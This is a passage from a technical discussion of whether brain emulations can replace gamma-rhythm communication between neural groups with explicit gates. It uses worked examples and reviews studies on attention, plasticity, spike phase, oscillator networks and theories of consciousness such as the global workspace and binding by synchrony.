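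A builder who can record only the total drive, 23.2, can't tell how much comes from each side, since two gates of 1.16 would give the same total. So the builder doubles the left group's rate to 20 spikes per second and leaves the right group's at 10. The extra 10 spikes per second raise the total by 13.2, to 36.4, so the left gate is 1.32. The other 10 units of the original drive come from the right group's 10 spikes per second, so its gate is 1.00. When the person attends to the right, the same test gives 1.00 for the left gate and 1.32 for the right.

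| Condition | Rates (left, right) | Gates (left, right) | Drive with the rhythm | Drive with the gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend left | 10, 10 | 1.32, 1.00 | 13.2, 10 | 13.2, 10 |
| Attend right | 10, 10 | 1.00, 1.32 | 10, 13.2 | 10, 13.2 |
| Attend left, right dot brighter (not used in the fit) | 10, 20 | 1.32, 1.00 | 13.2, 20 | 13.2, 20 |

The first two rows had to match exactly, because the builder calculated the gates from those drives. The third row does test the gates, and they pass because the rhythm's average effect is proportional to the firing rate. They might not pass if the brighter dot also changed the depth, frequency or phase of its group's rhythm.

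In that third row, the ignored dot has the larger effect on the receiving group with both the rhythm and the gates. If a builder set the gates to 1 and 0, the ignored dot would never get through. The model would then do the task better than the brain it is meant to emulate, and the emulated person would be harder to distract than the original.

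## What changes when a gate replaces the rhythm

In the example with two pathways, the gates reproduced the rhythm's average drive exactly. But neurons respond to their input from moment to moment, so two inputs with the same average can have quite different effects.

### Two drives with the same average

Take the left pathway from that example while the person attends to the left. With a rate of 10 and two aligned swings of 0.8, the drive at each instant is

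rhythmic drive = 10 × (1 + 0.8 cos ωt)²

This peaks at 32.4 once per cycle, falls to 0.4 half a cycle later and averages 13.2. The gated drive is a constant 13.2.

Now suppose the receiving cells respond to the square of their drive. This is a crude way to represent their stronger response to spikes that arrive together, for which Womelsdorf, Lima and colleagues, in *Orientation selectivity and noise correlation in awake monkey area V1* (2012), describe the target neurons as coincidence detectors. With the gate, the response is 13.2², or 174. With the rhythm, the average response is

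100 × average of (1 + 0.8 cos ωt)⁴ = 100 × (1 + 3 × 0.8² + ⅜ × 0.8⁴) = 307

which is 76 percent more. The emulated group would respond too weakly to the attended dot even though its average input was correct.

A builder can fix this by fitting the gate to the receiver's output instead of its drive. Raising the gate from 1.32 to 1.75 brings the constant drive to 17.53, whose square is 307. This works for this receiver, but a different receiver needs a different gate for the same sender.

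| What the receiver responds to | Output with the rhythm | Gate that matches it | Output with the rhythm if the sender's rate doubles | Output with the same gate if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drive | 13.2 | 1.32 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| The square of the drive | 307 | 1.75 | 1,229 | 1,229 |
| Only the part of the drive above 20 | 2.6 | 2.26 | 13.4 | 25.2 |

A model can handle differences between receiving groups by giving each pathway its own gate. But the cells within one group also differ in their thresholds, and a coarse emulation gives the whole group a single drive. For a receiver with a threshold, the correct gate also depends on the firing rate. In the last row, a gate that is exactly right at one rate gives nearly twice the correct output when the rate doubles.

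Tracking the variance as a second variable fixes part of this. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so a model that tracks both the average drive (13.2) and its variance (133) gets 174 + 133 = 307 without changing the original gate. Combining several inputs is harder. The sum of two equal inputs has four times the variance of one input if they swing in step, and no variance if they swing half a cycle apart, because the swings cancel. To add them correctly, the model needs their phase difference, which the gate was supposed to make unnecessary.

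### Learning that depends on gamma

Synapses change with use, and gamma rhythms seem to affect how they change. Galuske, Munk and Singer, in *Relation between gamma oscillations and neuronal plasticity in the visual cortex* (2019), showed anesthetized adult cats a moving grating of one orientation 272 times over about 45 minutes. In most sessions they also stimulated the midbrain reticular formation, a structure involved in arousal, just before the grating began to move. Such stimulation usually strengthens gamma rhythms in the visual cortex. Before and after each session, they mapped the orientations that cells preferred.

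With the stimulation, responses to the repeated orientation rose by 8 percent on average, and cells that had preferred an orientation 10 to 30° away shifted their preference towards it. Without the stimulation, responses to the repeated orientation fell, and nearby preferences shifted away from it. The changes lasted at least six hours, the longest interval the researchers measured.

The stimulation did not always strengthen gamma, so Galuske and colleagues sorted the sessions by gamma power, measured between 20 and 48 cycles per second. In sessions where power rose by at least 10 percent, cells that preferred nearby orientations shifted their preference towards the repeated one. In the other sessions, they showed no consistent shift. The shift also appeared when gamma power rose but firing rates did not.

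Gamma could have this effect because a synapse tends to strengthen when a spike arrives while the receiving cell is strongly excited and firing. A gamma rhythm brings the spike's arrival and the cell's firing within a few milliseconds of each other. Spikes scattered over time excite the receiving cell less, and weak excitation tends to weaken the synapse.

If learning in a gated emulation depended on firing rates alone, nothing would go wrong at first. The emulation would route signals correctly on the first day, but its synapses would then change in the wrong direction whenever gamma would have made the difference, and its wiring would gradually diverge from the original brain's. A builder could add a variable G for the strength of gamma in a group, calculate it from the group's drive, and use it in the learning rule:

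change in W = η × r(sender) × r(receiver) × (G − G₀)

Here η sets the speed of learning, and G₀ is the gamma strength at which weakening turns into strengthening. The rule reproduces the broad pattern in the cats. It treats all synapses between two groups alike, so it can't reproduce learning that depends on which of two particular cells fires first.

G may also be the wrong variable. Stimulating the arousal system activates nerve fibres that release acetylcholine, a chemical that promotes both gamma rhythms and synaptic change, so acetylcholine could be causing the learning as well as the gamma. Galuske and colleagues think gamma itself matters, because it predicted the changes and firing rate did not, but they acknowledge that they can't settle the question with their data. If acetylcholine is the cause, the builder needs a variable for acetylcholine, which a coarse model can include without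 any rhythm.

### Information in the phase of a spike

In *Gamma-Phase Shifting in Awake Monkey Visual Cortex* (2010), Vinck, Lima and colleagues found that V1 cells fire earlier in the gamma cycle when something drives them more strongly. They recorded from three macaques watching moving gratings. The average spike phase was 157° when cells fired least and 127° when they fired most, a shift of about 2 ms at 40 cycles per second. Between a cell's non-preferred and preferred orientations, the average shift was 21°, though in one cell it was 115°.

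The phase of a spike in the gamma cycle could give a receiver a quick measure of how strongly the sending cell is excited. A cell that fires 20 times per second spikes once every two cycles of a 40 Hz gamma rhythm, so a receiver can't work out its rate from a single cycle. But the phase of one spike carries some of that information. Early spikes may also have more effect, because they arrive before the cycle's inhibition has built up.

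A builder could repair this loss fairly easily by giving strongly driven cells more weight. In these recordings, phase depended on activation, with a slope of about −0.6° for each additional spike per second. A rate model already has the activation at every time step, so it doesn't need a faster way to read it. It lacks only the extra influence of the early spikes, which the added weight would supply.

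Researchers dispute how far this coding extends. An earlier study of V1 found no evidence that contrast or attention shifts the phase. Das and Ray (2018), in *Effect of Stimulus Contrast and Visual Attention on Spike-Gamma Phase Relationship*, point out that the spikes and field potentials in that study came from the same electrode, which could have biased its estimates. Vinck and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the rhythm on different electrodes from the spikes.

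Phase relations between sites are harder to recover from rates. According to *Shifts of Gamma Phase across Primary Visual Cortical Sites*, the phase difference between two sites in V1 carried information about which scene of a film was showing, while the gamma phase at each site alone carried very little. A gate alone does not provide this difference, so the builder would have to add a phase variable for each group and subtract to get the differences. The added variables may be unnecessary, because later brain areas may not use the information that an experimenter can extract from two electrodes.

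### Noise that neurons share

Neurons respond a little differently each time the same stimulus appears. If these fluctuations are independent, averaging over many cells removes most of them, but fluctuations that the cells share survive the averaging. For N cells that each have variance σ², with a correlation c between every pair, the variance of their average is

(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)c)

Womelsdorf and colleagues, using largely the same recordings as Vinck and colleagues, found an average correlation of 0.1 between cells in trials with weak gamma and no detectable correlation in trials with strong gamma. Firing rates were practically the same in both. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of 100 cells has 10.9 times the variance it would have if the cells were independent, so it is only about as reliable as the average of nine independent cells.

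The correlation also varied within the cycle. It was lowest for spikes close to a cell's usual phase and more than twice as high for spikes far from it. Spikes near the usual phase were also the most selective for orientation. This selectivity clearly depended on phase in 22 of 52 cells, and in those cells the difference between the best and worst phases was 57 percent of the cell's average selectivity.

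A receiver that responds mainly to spikes at the right phase would therefore get a cleaner signal than the sender's average. A gate multiplies that average, so opening it wider amplifies the shared noise along with the signal. A builder could add a noise term to each group and let c in the formula fall as gamma strength G rises. Separate gates for cells with different preferred orientations could sharpen the signal in the same way. Both additions would be based on a fairly small sample of at most 86 pairs of cells, recorded in three monkeys that were not doing a task with the gratings. The recordings also don't show that gamma causes the drop in correlation.

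### Several signals on one pathway

A gate multiplies everything on a pathway by the same number, which is a problem if the pathway carries two signals at once. Suppose a group's firing contains signals of strength 3 and 7, each as a swing at its own frequency:

r = 20 + 3 cos ω₁t + 7 cos ω₂t

A receiver tuned to the first frequency recovers the 3, and one tuned to the second recovers the 7. The average of r over many cycles is 20 whatever the two signals are, so a gate that acts on the average can't recover either. Akam and Kullmann's simulation with three rhythmic inputs shows that the scheme can work in principle.

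There is little evidence that a brain separates messages by the frequency of their rhythms. *Large Visual Stimuli Induce Two Distinct Gamma Oscillations in Primate Visual Cortex* describes two gamma rhythms in V1 of two monkeys that viewed full-screen gratings. At one example site, the rhythm between 45 and 70 cycles per second was strongest for gratings at 90°, and the one between 25 and 40 was strongest for gratings at 0°. One area can therefore produce two rhythms that depend on the image in different ways. But both rhythms reflected the orientation of the same grating, so they were hardly two separate messages, and finding them in V1 does not show that a later area can separate them. Besosa and colleagues' objection also applies, because a frequency that shifts with the image is an unreliable address.

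If some pathway does work this way, the builder can replace the pathway's single rate with one variable per signal and give each variable its own gate. In the example, the variables would be 3 and 7, and the receiver would get the one the controller selected. The builder has to know beforehand how many signals share the pathway and what each represents, whereas a resonating receiver would need only the right frequency.

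### Computing with oscillations

So far, the rhythm has carried signals or cleaned them up. Some neuroscientists think it also does computation of its own. Effenberger, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *The functional role of oscillatory dynamics in neocortical circuits*, tested this by building artificial neural networks in which every node is a damped harmonic oscillator. Such a node behaves like a weight on a spring that gradually comes to rest:

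x″ = input − 2d x′ − ω²x

Here x is the node's activity, x′ is how fast it is changing, x″ is its acceleration, ω is its natural frequency, and d is the damping. If d reaches ω, the node stops oscillating and the effect of a push dies away. Effenberger and colleagues could therefore turn off the oscillation by adjusting the damping, without changing the rest of the network.

Researchers trained oscillating networks to recognise handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time, to recognise spoken digits, and to predict a mathematical time series. They compared these networks with others, including two standard designs, LSTM and GRU, that learn to open and close explicit gates. With about the same number of trainable parameters, the oscillating networks learned faster, tolerated more noise and reached higher accuracy. The advantage was largest in small networks. Accuracy fell when the researchers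 raised the damping past the point where oscillation stops.

This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of rhythms and gates, but the digit task favoured oscillators. The images are 28 pixels wide, so a vertical line read out row by row becomes a pulse every 28 steps, and the nodes worked best with a natural frequency of about one cycle per 28 steps. When the researchers scrambled the pixel order, which destroys this pattern, the oscillating networks kept their tolerance of noise. Some networks of simple leaky integrators also did well after tuning. Two of the researchers have applied for a patent on hardware that uses the design.

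The comparison also concerns learning a task from scratch with few parameters, whereas an emulation copies a brain that has already learned. A gated emulation could need more parameters than an oscillating one and still do the same things. The way the trained networks work is a greater problem for gates. Waves from different nodes interfere, and the pattern across the network represents the stimulus. When the researchers silenced one node in a 16-node network, the remaining nodes' preferred stimuli changed immediately, in some cases dramatically. If the cortex works like this, each pathway's influence depends on what all the others are doing, so a builder can't fit the gates one pathway at a time.

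Singer (2025), one of the paper's authors, concludes that oscillations matter in the brain because coupled oscillators can perform analog computation. The evidence is that trained oscillating networks perform well and resemble the cortex in many ways, which makes the idea plausible but doesn't show that the cortex uses the same method. A two-layer network failed to learn when both layers used the same frequency band, because activity in one layer interfered with the other. This result favours explicit gates, which have no frequency bands to keep apart.

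Each node in these networks represents the combined activity of a population, so any advantage the networks get from oscillation does not require spikes. Each node needs two numbers, x and x′, which together determine the amplitude and phase of its rhythm.

### What opens the gate

The builder of a gate has to supply a controller for it, whereas in a rhythmic network some of the control can arise from the rhythms themselves. Battaglia, Witt and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic effective connectivity of inter-areal brain circuits*, simulated two or three brain areas, each with thousands of spiking neurons and a rhythm of about 50 cycles per second. When the connections between areas were weak and inhibition within each area was strong, one area's rhythm settled ahead of the other's. Influence then ran only from the leading area to the following one, although the connections were equally strong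 in both directions.

Either area could take the lead, and with three areas there were six possible orders. A brief input at the right moment in the cycle reversed the direction within a few cycles without changing any synapse, and the information in the cells' spikes followed the new direction. Stronger connections made the arrangement less stable. At intermediate strength the lagging area also had some influence on the leading one, and at high strength the areas kept exchanging the lead.

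Nothing in the expression a × W × r makes one direction win or keeps it in place afterwards. A builder could add a variable that does:

τ dx/dt = x − x³ + u

With no input (u = 0), x settles at either 1 or −1 and stays there. If positive x opens the gate from A to B and negative x opens the gate from B to A, the direction of routing also persists. An input u that pushes against the current direction reverses that direction if the input is stronger than 0.385 and lasts long enough.

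This restores the persistence and the reversals, but the reversals don't depend on when a pulse arrives. In the simulations by Battaglia and colleagues, a pulse reversed the direction reliably only if it arrived at a suitable phase. A model without phase can reverse on every pulse, or at random with a realistic probability. If it reverses at random, the emulated person's attention might switch as often as the original's would, but on different occasions.

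Rhythmic models need outside instructions too. Priscilla Greenwood and Lawrence Ward's *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* presents a model in which alpha rhythms from the pulvinar organise the gamma rhythms in V1 and V2, which improves communication between the two areas. The thalamic reticular nucleus, a group of inhibitory cells in the thalamus, controls which cortical groups receive the alpha rhythm. To select one stimulus, higher cortical areas excite the reticular cells that block the alpha rhythm for all the others. A sudden bright flash can override this selection and draw attention. The model leaves out where the higher areas' instruction comes from. Its reticular nucleus already switches the rhythm on and off for each group, so a builder who replaced the rhythm with a gate on the signal could keep the same controller.

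### Population models that keep phase

Most of the losses described so far come from dropping phase, and a model can drop individual spikes without dropping phase. Pérez-Cervera, Seara and Huguet (2019), in *Phase-locked states in oscillating neural networks and their role in neural communication*, use the Wilson–Cowan equations, a standard population model with one rate for excitatory cells and one for inhibitory cells:

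dE/dt = −E + S(13E − 12I + 2.5 + A p(t))

dI/dt = −I + S(6E − 3I)

E and I are the rates of the two populations, S is a curve that flattens out at low and high input and has a slightly different shape for each population, and p(t) is a rhythmic input of strength A from another group. The two populations interact in a way that makes the model oscillate on its own, and its rhythm can lock to the input at a phase where the input has a strong effect, as CTC requires.

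For some input strengths and frequencies, the model has two stable states. Communication could then switch on or off without any change in the connections, a built-in control that a plain gate lacks. In another state, the receiver completes one cycle for every two of the input, so only every second volley arrives at the same phase of the receiver's cycle. Pérez-Cervera and colleagues interpret this as a way to respond to one signal and ignore another.

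Greenwood and Ward compared a model of this kind with a spiking one. Quax and colleagues had simulated two cortical areas with spiking neurons and an alpha input from the pulvinar. The effects were largest when the alpha rhythms reaching the two areas differed in phase by 90°. Greenwood and Ward replaced each area with one excitatory and one inhibitory variable plus random noise, and got the same results. They also explained why the phase mattered by proving that, for sums of alpha and gamma waves like these, coherence is greatest when the alpha rhythms have the same phase difference as the gamma rhythms. In one run with matching differences, the coherence between the areas was 0.64. In a run where the alpha rhythms were half a cycle off, it was 0.51, and the second area's extra response to a new signal was less than half as large.

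Greenwood and Ward infer that the oscillations are essential in this situation and the details of the spiking are not. That conclusion fits Ward's theory of consciousness, which gives synchronous activity a central place, though the simulation is evidence only about signal transfer. The simulation also showed a limit of the mechanism, since the response was enhanced only in a burst at the start of the signal. For this and other reasons, Greenwood and Ward think coherence through communication might operate alongside CTC or instead of it.

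A more systematic way to model the circuit without individual spikes is to derive the population equations from the spiking network. *Macroscopic phase resetting-curves determine oscillatory coherence and signal transfer* (Dumont and Gutkin, 2018) starts with a simulated circuit of 5,000 excitatory and 5,000 inhibitory neurons that differ in excitability. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, eight equations describe the circuit's average firing rates, voltages and synaptic currents. The firing rates from these equations closely matched those in the full simulation.

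From the eight equations Dumont and Gutkin calculated a phase-resetting curve, which gives the amount by which a small input at each phase moves the rhythm forward or back. For two such circuits with weak connections between them, a single equation for their phase difference θ is then enough:

dθ/dt = H(θ)

The function H comes from the phase-resetting curves, the connections and the travel time between the circuits. The circuits settle at a phase difference where H is zero and small disturbances die away. Identical circuits can settle with one leading the other only if there is a travel delay between them. When one leads, signals pass more easily in one direction, much as in the simulations by Battaglia and colleagues. The method assumes that the connections between circuits are weak and that every cell within a circuit connects to every other, so it may be less accurate for real cortex.

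Some evidence suggests that real gamma rhythms can be treated this way. *Spontaneous variability in gamma dynamics described by a damped harmonic oscillator* reports that larger gamma cycles tend to last longer in V1 of awake macaques. It compares the rhythm with the same spring-like oscillator that Effenberger and colleagues used, driven by random noise.

Reducing 10,000 neurons to eight variables saves most of the computation, but the model still has to advance in steps of about 1 ms, which is 14° of a 40 Hz cycle. A gate with a 50 ms time constant can take steps several times longer. Fitting the model also requires recordings fast enough to show phase and travel times.

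Population models that preserve phase still lose whatever depends on particular cells. In Battaglia and colleagues' study, a simple rate model reproduced the spiking network's phase relations. But the information whose flow they measured lay in which cells fired in each cycle, and the rhythm only carried it. The rate model has the rhythm but no individual cells, so it cannot represent that information. Dividing a group into smaller groups with different preferences would recover some of what is lost, but would require more equations.

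| Function | Gate alone | Gate with additions | Population model that keeps phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving competing signals the right average weight | Yes, in the conditions used to fit it | Yes | Yes, if its rhythms lock as the brain's do |
| Driving receivers that respond nonlinearly | Only after refitting for each receiver | Mostly, if the model tracks variance | Yes, apart from differences between cells in a group |
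| Learning that depends on gamma | No | Partly, with a variable for gamma strength or acetylcholine | Partly, since it has no individual synapses |
| Information in a cell's spike phase | No | Mostly, with extra weight for strongly driven cells | Only for whole groups |
| Phase differences between places | No | Only with a phase variable for each group | Yes |
| Lower shared noise when gamma is strong | No | Yes, with a noise term that depends on gamma strength | Only with an added noise term |
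| Several signals at different frequencies | No | Yes, with one variable and one gate per signal | Yes, if the receiver resonates |
| Computation through interfering waves | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| Direction of flow that arises from the network | No | Partly, with a two-state variable that ignores pulse timing | Yes |

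## Theories of consciousness that need synchrony only for communication

Whether removing a rhythm from an emulation affects consciousness depends on the theory of consciousness. CTC is a theory of communication between groups of neurons, and it could be true of an animal that had no experiences. Connecting it with consciousness takes a further claim, such as that a person becomes conscious of something only when signals about it reach certain parts of the brain. On a theory of that kind, a gate that delivered the same signals would do as well as a rhythm.

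Modolo, Hassan and colleagues (2019), in *Decoding the circuitry of consciousness*, treat CTC as one of the brain's "means of communication", alongside gating by inhibition, and argue that consciousness depends on flexible communication between areas. They suggest that in patients whose injuries have destroyed long-range fibres, distant areas may no longer be able to set up the gamma activity that CTC requires. On this account, the loss of gamma matters because the areas stop exchanging information. They also argue that more synchrony is not always better, because if activity in one area spread along every available connection, the brain would produce a massive synchronized response that carried little information.

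### The global workspace

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for recognising faces or locating sounds, which work in parallel and unconsciously. In this theory, a person becomes conscious of something, such as a face, when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, so that processors for memory, speech, planning and action can all use it.

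Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and colleagues turned this into a theory about neurons in 1998. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) reviews the theory. The workspace consists of neurons with long axons, which are found in many brain areas but are especially dense in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. These neurons receive signals from the processors and send signals back. When a signal is strong enough, the loops between areas amplify it until a subset of workspace neurons suddenly becomes active together and inhibits the rest. Proponents call this ignition. In human recordings, brain activity on trials where people consciously perceive a stimulus suddenly diverges from activity on trials where they don't, about 200 to 300 ms after the stimulus appears.

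A 2018 experiment by van Vugt and colleagues, described by Mashour and colleagues, shows what ignition looks like in individual brain areas. The researchers recorded from V1, V4 and the prefrontal cortex while monkeys reported faint stimuli by moving their eyes. The monkeys sometimes reported a stimulus and sometimes missed the same one. Missed stimuli still activated V1 and V4, but only reported ones produced strong, sustained firing in the prefrontal cortex. Very weak signals tended to die out between V1 and V4, and stronger ones between V4 and the prefrontal cortex. When the monkeys reported a stimulus that was not there, the prefrontal cortex had ignited on its own. All these differences were in firing rates, which a coarse emulation can represent.

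### What synchrony does in the workspace theory

*Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* quotes Dehaene and Lionel Naccache as writing that information becomes conscious when attention mobilises the neurons that represent it into a "brain-scale state of coherent activity". "Coherent" could mean that the neurons' rhythms are locked in phase, or only that the neurons are active together and represent the same thing. The passage then identifies the conscious state with the global availability of the information, and the coherent activity is how the brain makes the information available.

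Robinson (2009), in *Exploring the "Global Workspace" of Consciousness*, reports on a study by Raphael Gaillard, Naccache and colleagues in which conscious visual information spread quickly across the brain and provoked synchronized activity, while nonconscious information did not. Coherence through communication would also predict this correlation, because signals that spread widely should produce coherent activity wherever they arrive.

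In spiking-neuron simulations of the theory, ignition was accompanied by stronger gamma rhythms and synchrony between areas. Mashour and colleagues attribute the ignition itself to feedback connections, which amplified the incoming signal in a cascade. They also cite evidence that when monkeys lost consciousness under the anesthetic propofol, a frontal and a parietal area that both help direct the eyes became excessively synchronized. They expect this would restrict the transfer of information.

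In the 1998 version of the theory, workspace neurons act somewhat like explicit gates, because their descending connections let them "selectively mobilize or suppress" the contribution of particular processors. Mashour and colleagues call the workspace a distributed "router". Neither description requires routing to use phase.

The evidence for CTC also comes mostly from an earlier stage of processing than the one the workspace theory is about. *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) describes attention as a series of unconscious sieves, with conscious access as a separate final step. For instance, an invisible cue can draw a person's attention. If gamma phase selects which shape's signal gets from V2 to V4, it operates one of these sieves. An attended signal could pass through it and still fail to ignite the workspace.

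### A gate that produces the same broadcast

Suppose a workspace group switches fully on when its total input exceeds 1 and otherwise stays off. Once it is on, its own feedback connections supply an input of 1.2, so it stays on after the stimulus has gone. Suppose the left and right dots each send it a signal of 0.8, and the pathways have the effective weights from the earlier example, 1.32 for the attended dot and 1.00 for the ignored one. The attended dot supplies 1.32 × 0.8 = 1.06, which switches the group on. The ignored dot supplies only 0.8, so its signal fades. A fairly small difference in weight therefore determines whether a dot is seen.

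Gates of 1.32 and 1.00 give the same result as the rhythm if the workspace group responds to its average input. With the rhythm, the attended input swings between about 0.03 and 2.6 in every cycle, and the ignored input, at a different frequency, also peaks well above 1. A group that responded instantly would ignite for both dots. Suppose instead that the group smooths its input with a time constant of 100 ms, roughly that of the slow NMDA receptors that carry the feedback in the theory. The attended input then stays just above 1 and the ignored input stays below 0.9, which matches the result with the gates.

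The threshold also magnifies small errors. With a gate of 1.24, which is 6 percent too low, the attended dot supplies 0.99 and is never consciously seen. A builder therefore has to fit the gates to the outcome that matters in the theory, which is whether the signal ignites the workspace, and reproduce the noise that makes the same faint stimulus visible on one trial and invisible on the next.

Once a content has entered the workspace, the workspace has to send it to all the processors and keep rival contents out. A gated model can do this by opening the outgoing pathways for one content at a time. An emulation that worked this way would meet the theory's conditions for consciousness without any phase relations. If its gates let through a different content than the original brain would have, the emulation would still be conscious under the theory, but of something the original person would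 have missed.

### What Dehaene and colleagues say about machines

Dehaene and colleagues distinguish two kinds of computation that people call consciousness. C1 is global availability, the selection of information for broadcasting. C2 is self-monitoring, the ability to judge one's own processing, such as knowing how confident to be in a decision. Their example is a car whose fuel light comes on. The light changes nothing else in the car, which keeps burning fuel and drives past petrol stations that may be marked on its own map. With C1, the other modules would get the information and work together on the problem. With C2, the car would also keep track of its abilities and limits, including that it has a map.

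This account does not mention rhythm, and the machines that Dehaene and colleagues offer as precedents route information explicitly. They compare the workspace to the "blackboard" programs of the 1960s, in which one module posted information where the others could read it. They suggest that PathNet, a system that learns which path through its many small neural networks suits a given task, may be a first step towards the flexibility of conscious primates. They conclude that the evidence is compatible with consciousness arising from "nothing more than specific computations". On that view, a gated emulation that performed both C1 and C2 would have what consciousness requires. For C2, its gates would have to carry signals about confidence and error as well as about the world.

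Olivia Carter, Jakob Hohwy, Christof Koch and colleagues objected in a 2018 letter to *Science* that the question is whether machines have subjective experiences, and that neither C1 nor C2 is necessary or sufficient for those. Dehaene and colleagues replied that Carter's group was assuming its conclusion, because subjective experiences may simply be representations that are globally available and monitored. They pointed to blindsight, in which people with damage to V1 can locate objects that they say they cannot see. These people lose C1, C2 and the experience together. The example shows that the three go together in human brains, but not whether they would in a machine.

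### The 2025 test of two theories

The workspace theory and its main rival, integrated information theory (IIT), both make predictions about synchrony, which the Cogitate Consortium tested. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and researchers who backed neither collected and analysed the data. IIT holds that consciousness is a network's intrinsic ability to influence itself, and locates it mainly in the back of the cortex.

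The 256 participants were shown clearly visible images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The main analyses used images that were irrelevant to the participants' task. Some participants had fMRI, which measures blood flow, and others had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull.

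IIT predicted that areas specialised for faces or objects would stay synchronized with V1 and V2 in the gamma range for as long as the person saw the image. The workspace theory predicted a brief period of gamma or beta synchrony between the specialised areas and the prefrontal cortex, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the image appeared. The agreed measure, pairwise phase consistency, compares the phase difference θ between two recordings across every pair of trials j and k:

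consistency = average of cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

Like coherence, it is high when the phase difference is stable, and it can be high even when two areas do not interact. If an image always makes one area respond after 100 ms and another after 120 ms, their recordings will show the same phase difference on every trial. Ferrante and colleagues therefore checked how much of the synchrony came from such responses to the image.

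They then tried a second measure that they had not planned as the main test. After removing the average response to the image, they checked whether signals in two areas grew and shrank together, regardless of their phases.

| Measure | Specialised areas with V1 and V2 | Specialised areas with the prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Phase, from electrodes | Brief, below 25 cycles per second, mostly explained by the response to the image | None in the predicted period |
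| Phase, from MEG | Brief, below 25 cycles per second, mostly explained by the response to the image | The same |
| Strength, from electrodes | Brief, mostly for objects | Present in the gamma range for faces and objects, in the predicted period |
| Strength, from MEG | Brief, for faces only | Brief, for faces only |

Neither theory's prediction held on the agreed measure. This was the study's most direct challenge to IIT because, according to the theory, the state of the network, including its connectivity, specifies what a person experiences. The second measure fitted the workspace theory better, but it was exploratory. Ferrante and colleagues call both results synchrony, although only the first concerns phase. An emulation that represents each group's gamma strength as a single variable could reproduce links between those strengths without simulating gamma cycles.

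These results make it a little more plausible that a broadcast can happen without phase alignment between distant areas, but the evidence is weak. Estimates of phase from large-scale recordings are noisy, so the experiment could have missed real phase-locking. Only 12 electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, which limits the test of IIT more than the test of its rival. Since the participants saw every image, the experiment could not compare synchrony for seen and unseen images.

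Ferrante and colleagues also distinguish each theory's computational core from its proposed biological implementation, which supporters can change without giving up the core. In workspace theory, the core is the broadcast, and long-range synchrony is part of the implementation. A supporter could therefore drop synchrony altogether and keep the claim about broadcast, which a gated emulation would still need to satisfy.

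Some evidence counts against that claim. The workspace theory predicted a second ignition in the prefrontal cortex when an image disappeared, but none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. The electrodes and fMRI also found no information there about which way a face was pointing, though participants could see it. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of the theory have published their own reading of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in non-human primates and mice, in which researchers can more easily record the spikes of single cells and measure their timing directly.

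### Crick and Koch's competing coalitions

In 1990, Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that neurons firing together at around 40 cycles per second might be what makes a content conscious. They went through many successive models (Dehaene 2026), and by 2003, in *A Framework for Consciousness*, they no longer thought synchronized firing was sufficient for consciousness. They described coalitions of neurons, which are groups spread over several brain areas whose members support one another. Coalitions compete, and the winner represents what the person is conscious of. Synchrony probably helped a new coalition compete with its rivals. It might not occur when a scene was too simple to cause competition, and a coalition that had already won might continue without it.

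Synchrony could strengthen a coalition by increasing the weight of the connections among its members. Suppose the members receive an input of 1 from outside, and each unit of their activity returns 0.6 through these connections. Their activity settles at 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. If synchrony multiplies the weights by 1.32, the returned fraction rises to 0.79 and the activity settles at 4.8, nearly twice as high.

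A gate can supply the same advantage, but the builder must apply it to the connections within the coalition. Applying the same factor of 1.32 only to the input from outside would raise the activity to 3.3. A coalition of four groups has 12 one-way connections between its members, and because coalitions form and dissolve, no fixed set of gates will work for all of them. The controller would have to recognise which groups are supporting one another and raise the weights between them. Crick and Koch's theory would then no longer need the rhythm.

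### Binding by synchrony

In the theories so far, the rhythm helps a signal to reach its destination or prevail over competing signals. In the binding-by-synchrony hypothesis, timing marks which signals belong to the same object. Suppose a person sees a red square and a blue circle, and that separate groups of cells represent red, blue, square and circle. If the scene changes to a blue square and a red circle, the same four groups are active at the same rates, so the rates alone don't indicate which colour goes with which shape. The binding problem is how the brain marks these pairings.

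*Neural synchrony in cortical networks* traces the proposed solution to Milner and von der Malsburg, and then to Wolf Singer, Andreas Engel and their colleagues. In this proposal, cells that represent features of one object fire within milliseconds of one another, and cells that represent another object fire at a different moment. *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex* recounts how Singer's group came to the idea through an accidental finding in kittens. Neurons in visual cortex that responded to a continuous contour synchronized their spikes even when up to 7 mm apart. A receiving cell that responds best to coincident spikes could pick out such a group quickly, whatever the group's firing rate.

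| Group | Firing rate in both scenes | Phase for red square, blue circle | Phase for blue square, red circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 0° | 0° |
| Blue | 10 | 180° | 180° |
| Square | 10 | 0° | 180° |
| Circle | 10 | 180° | 0° |

Take a cell that detects red squares by multiplying its input from the red group by its input from the square group. If both rates swing with a depth s, its average response is

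r(red) × r(square) × (1 + (s²/2) cos(φ(red) − φ(square)))

With s at 0.8, this is 132 when the two groups are in phase and 68 when they are half a cycle apart. The mathematics is the same as in the effective-weight formula, but the phase difference is between two senders rather than between a sender and a receiver, as in CTC.

A model without phase gives 100 for every pairing in both scenes. Gates alone don't help, because they multiply the same four rates in either scene. The controller could raise the gates for red and square together, but only if it already had the information that they belonged to the same object.

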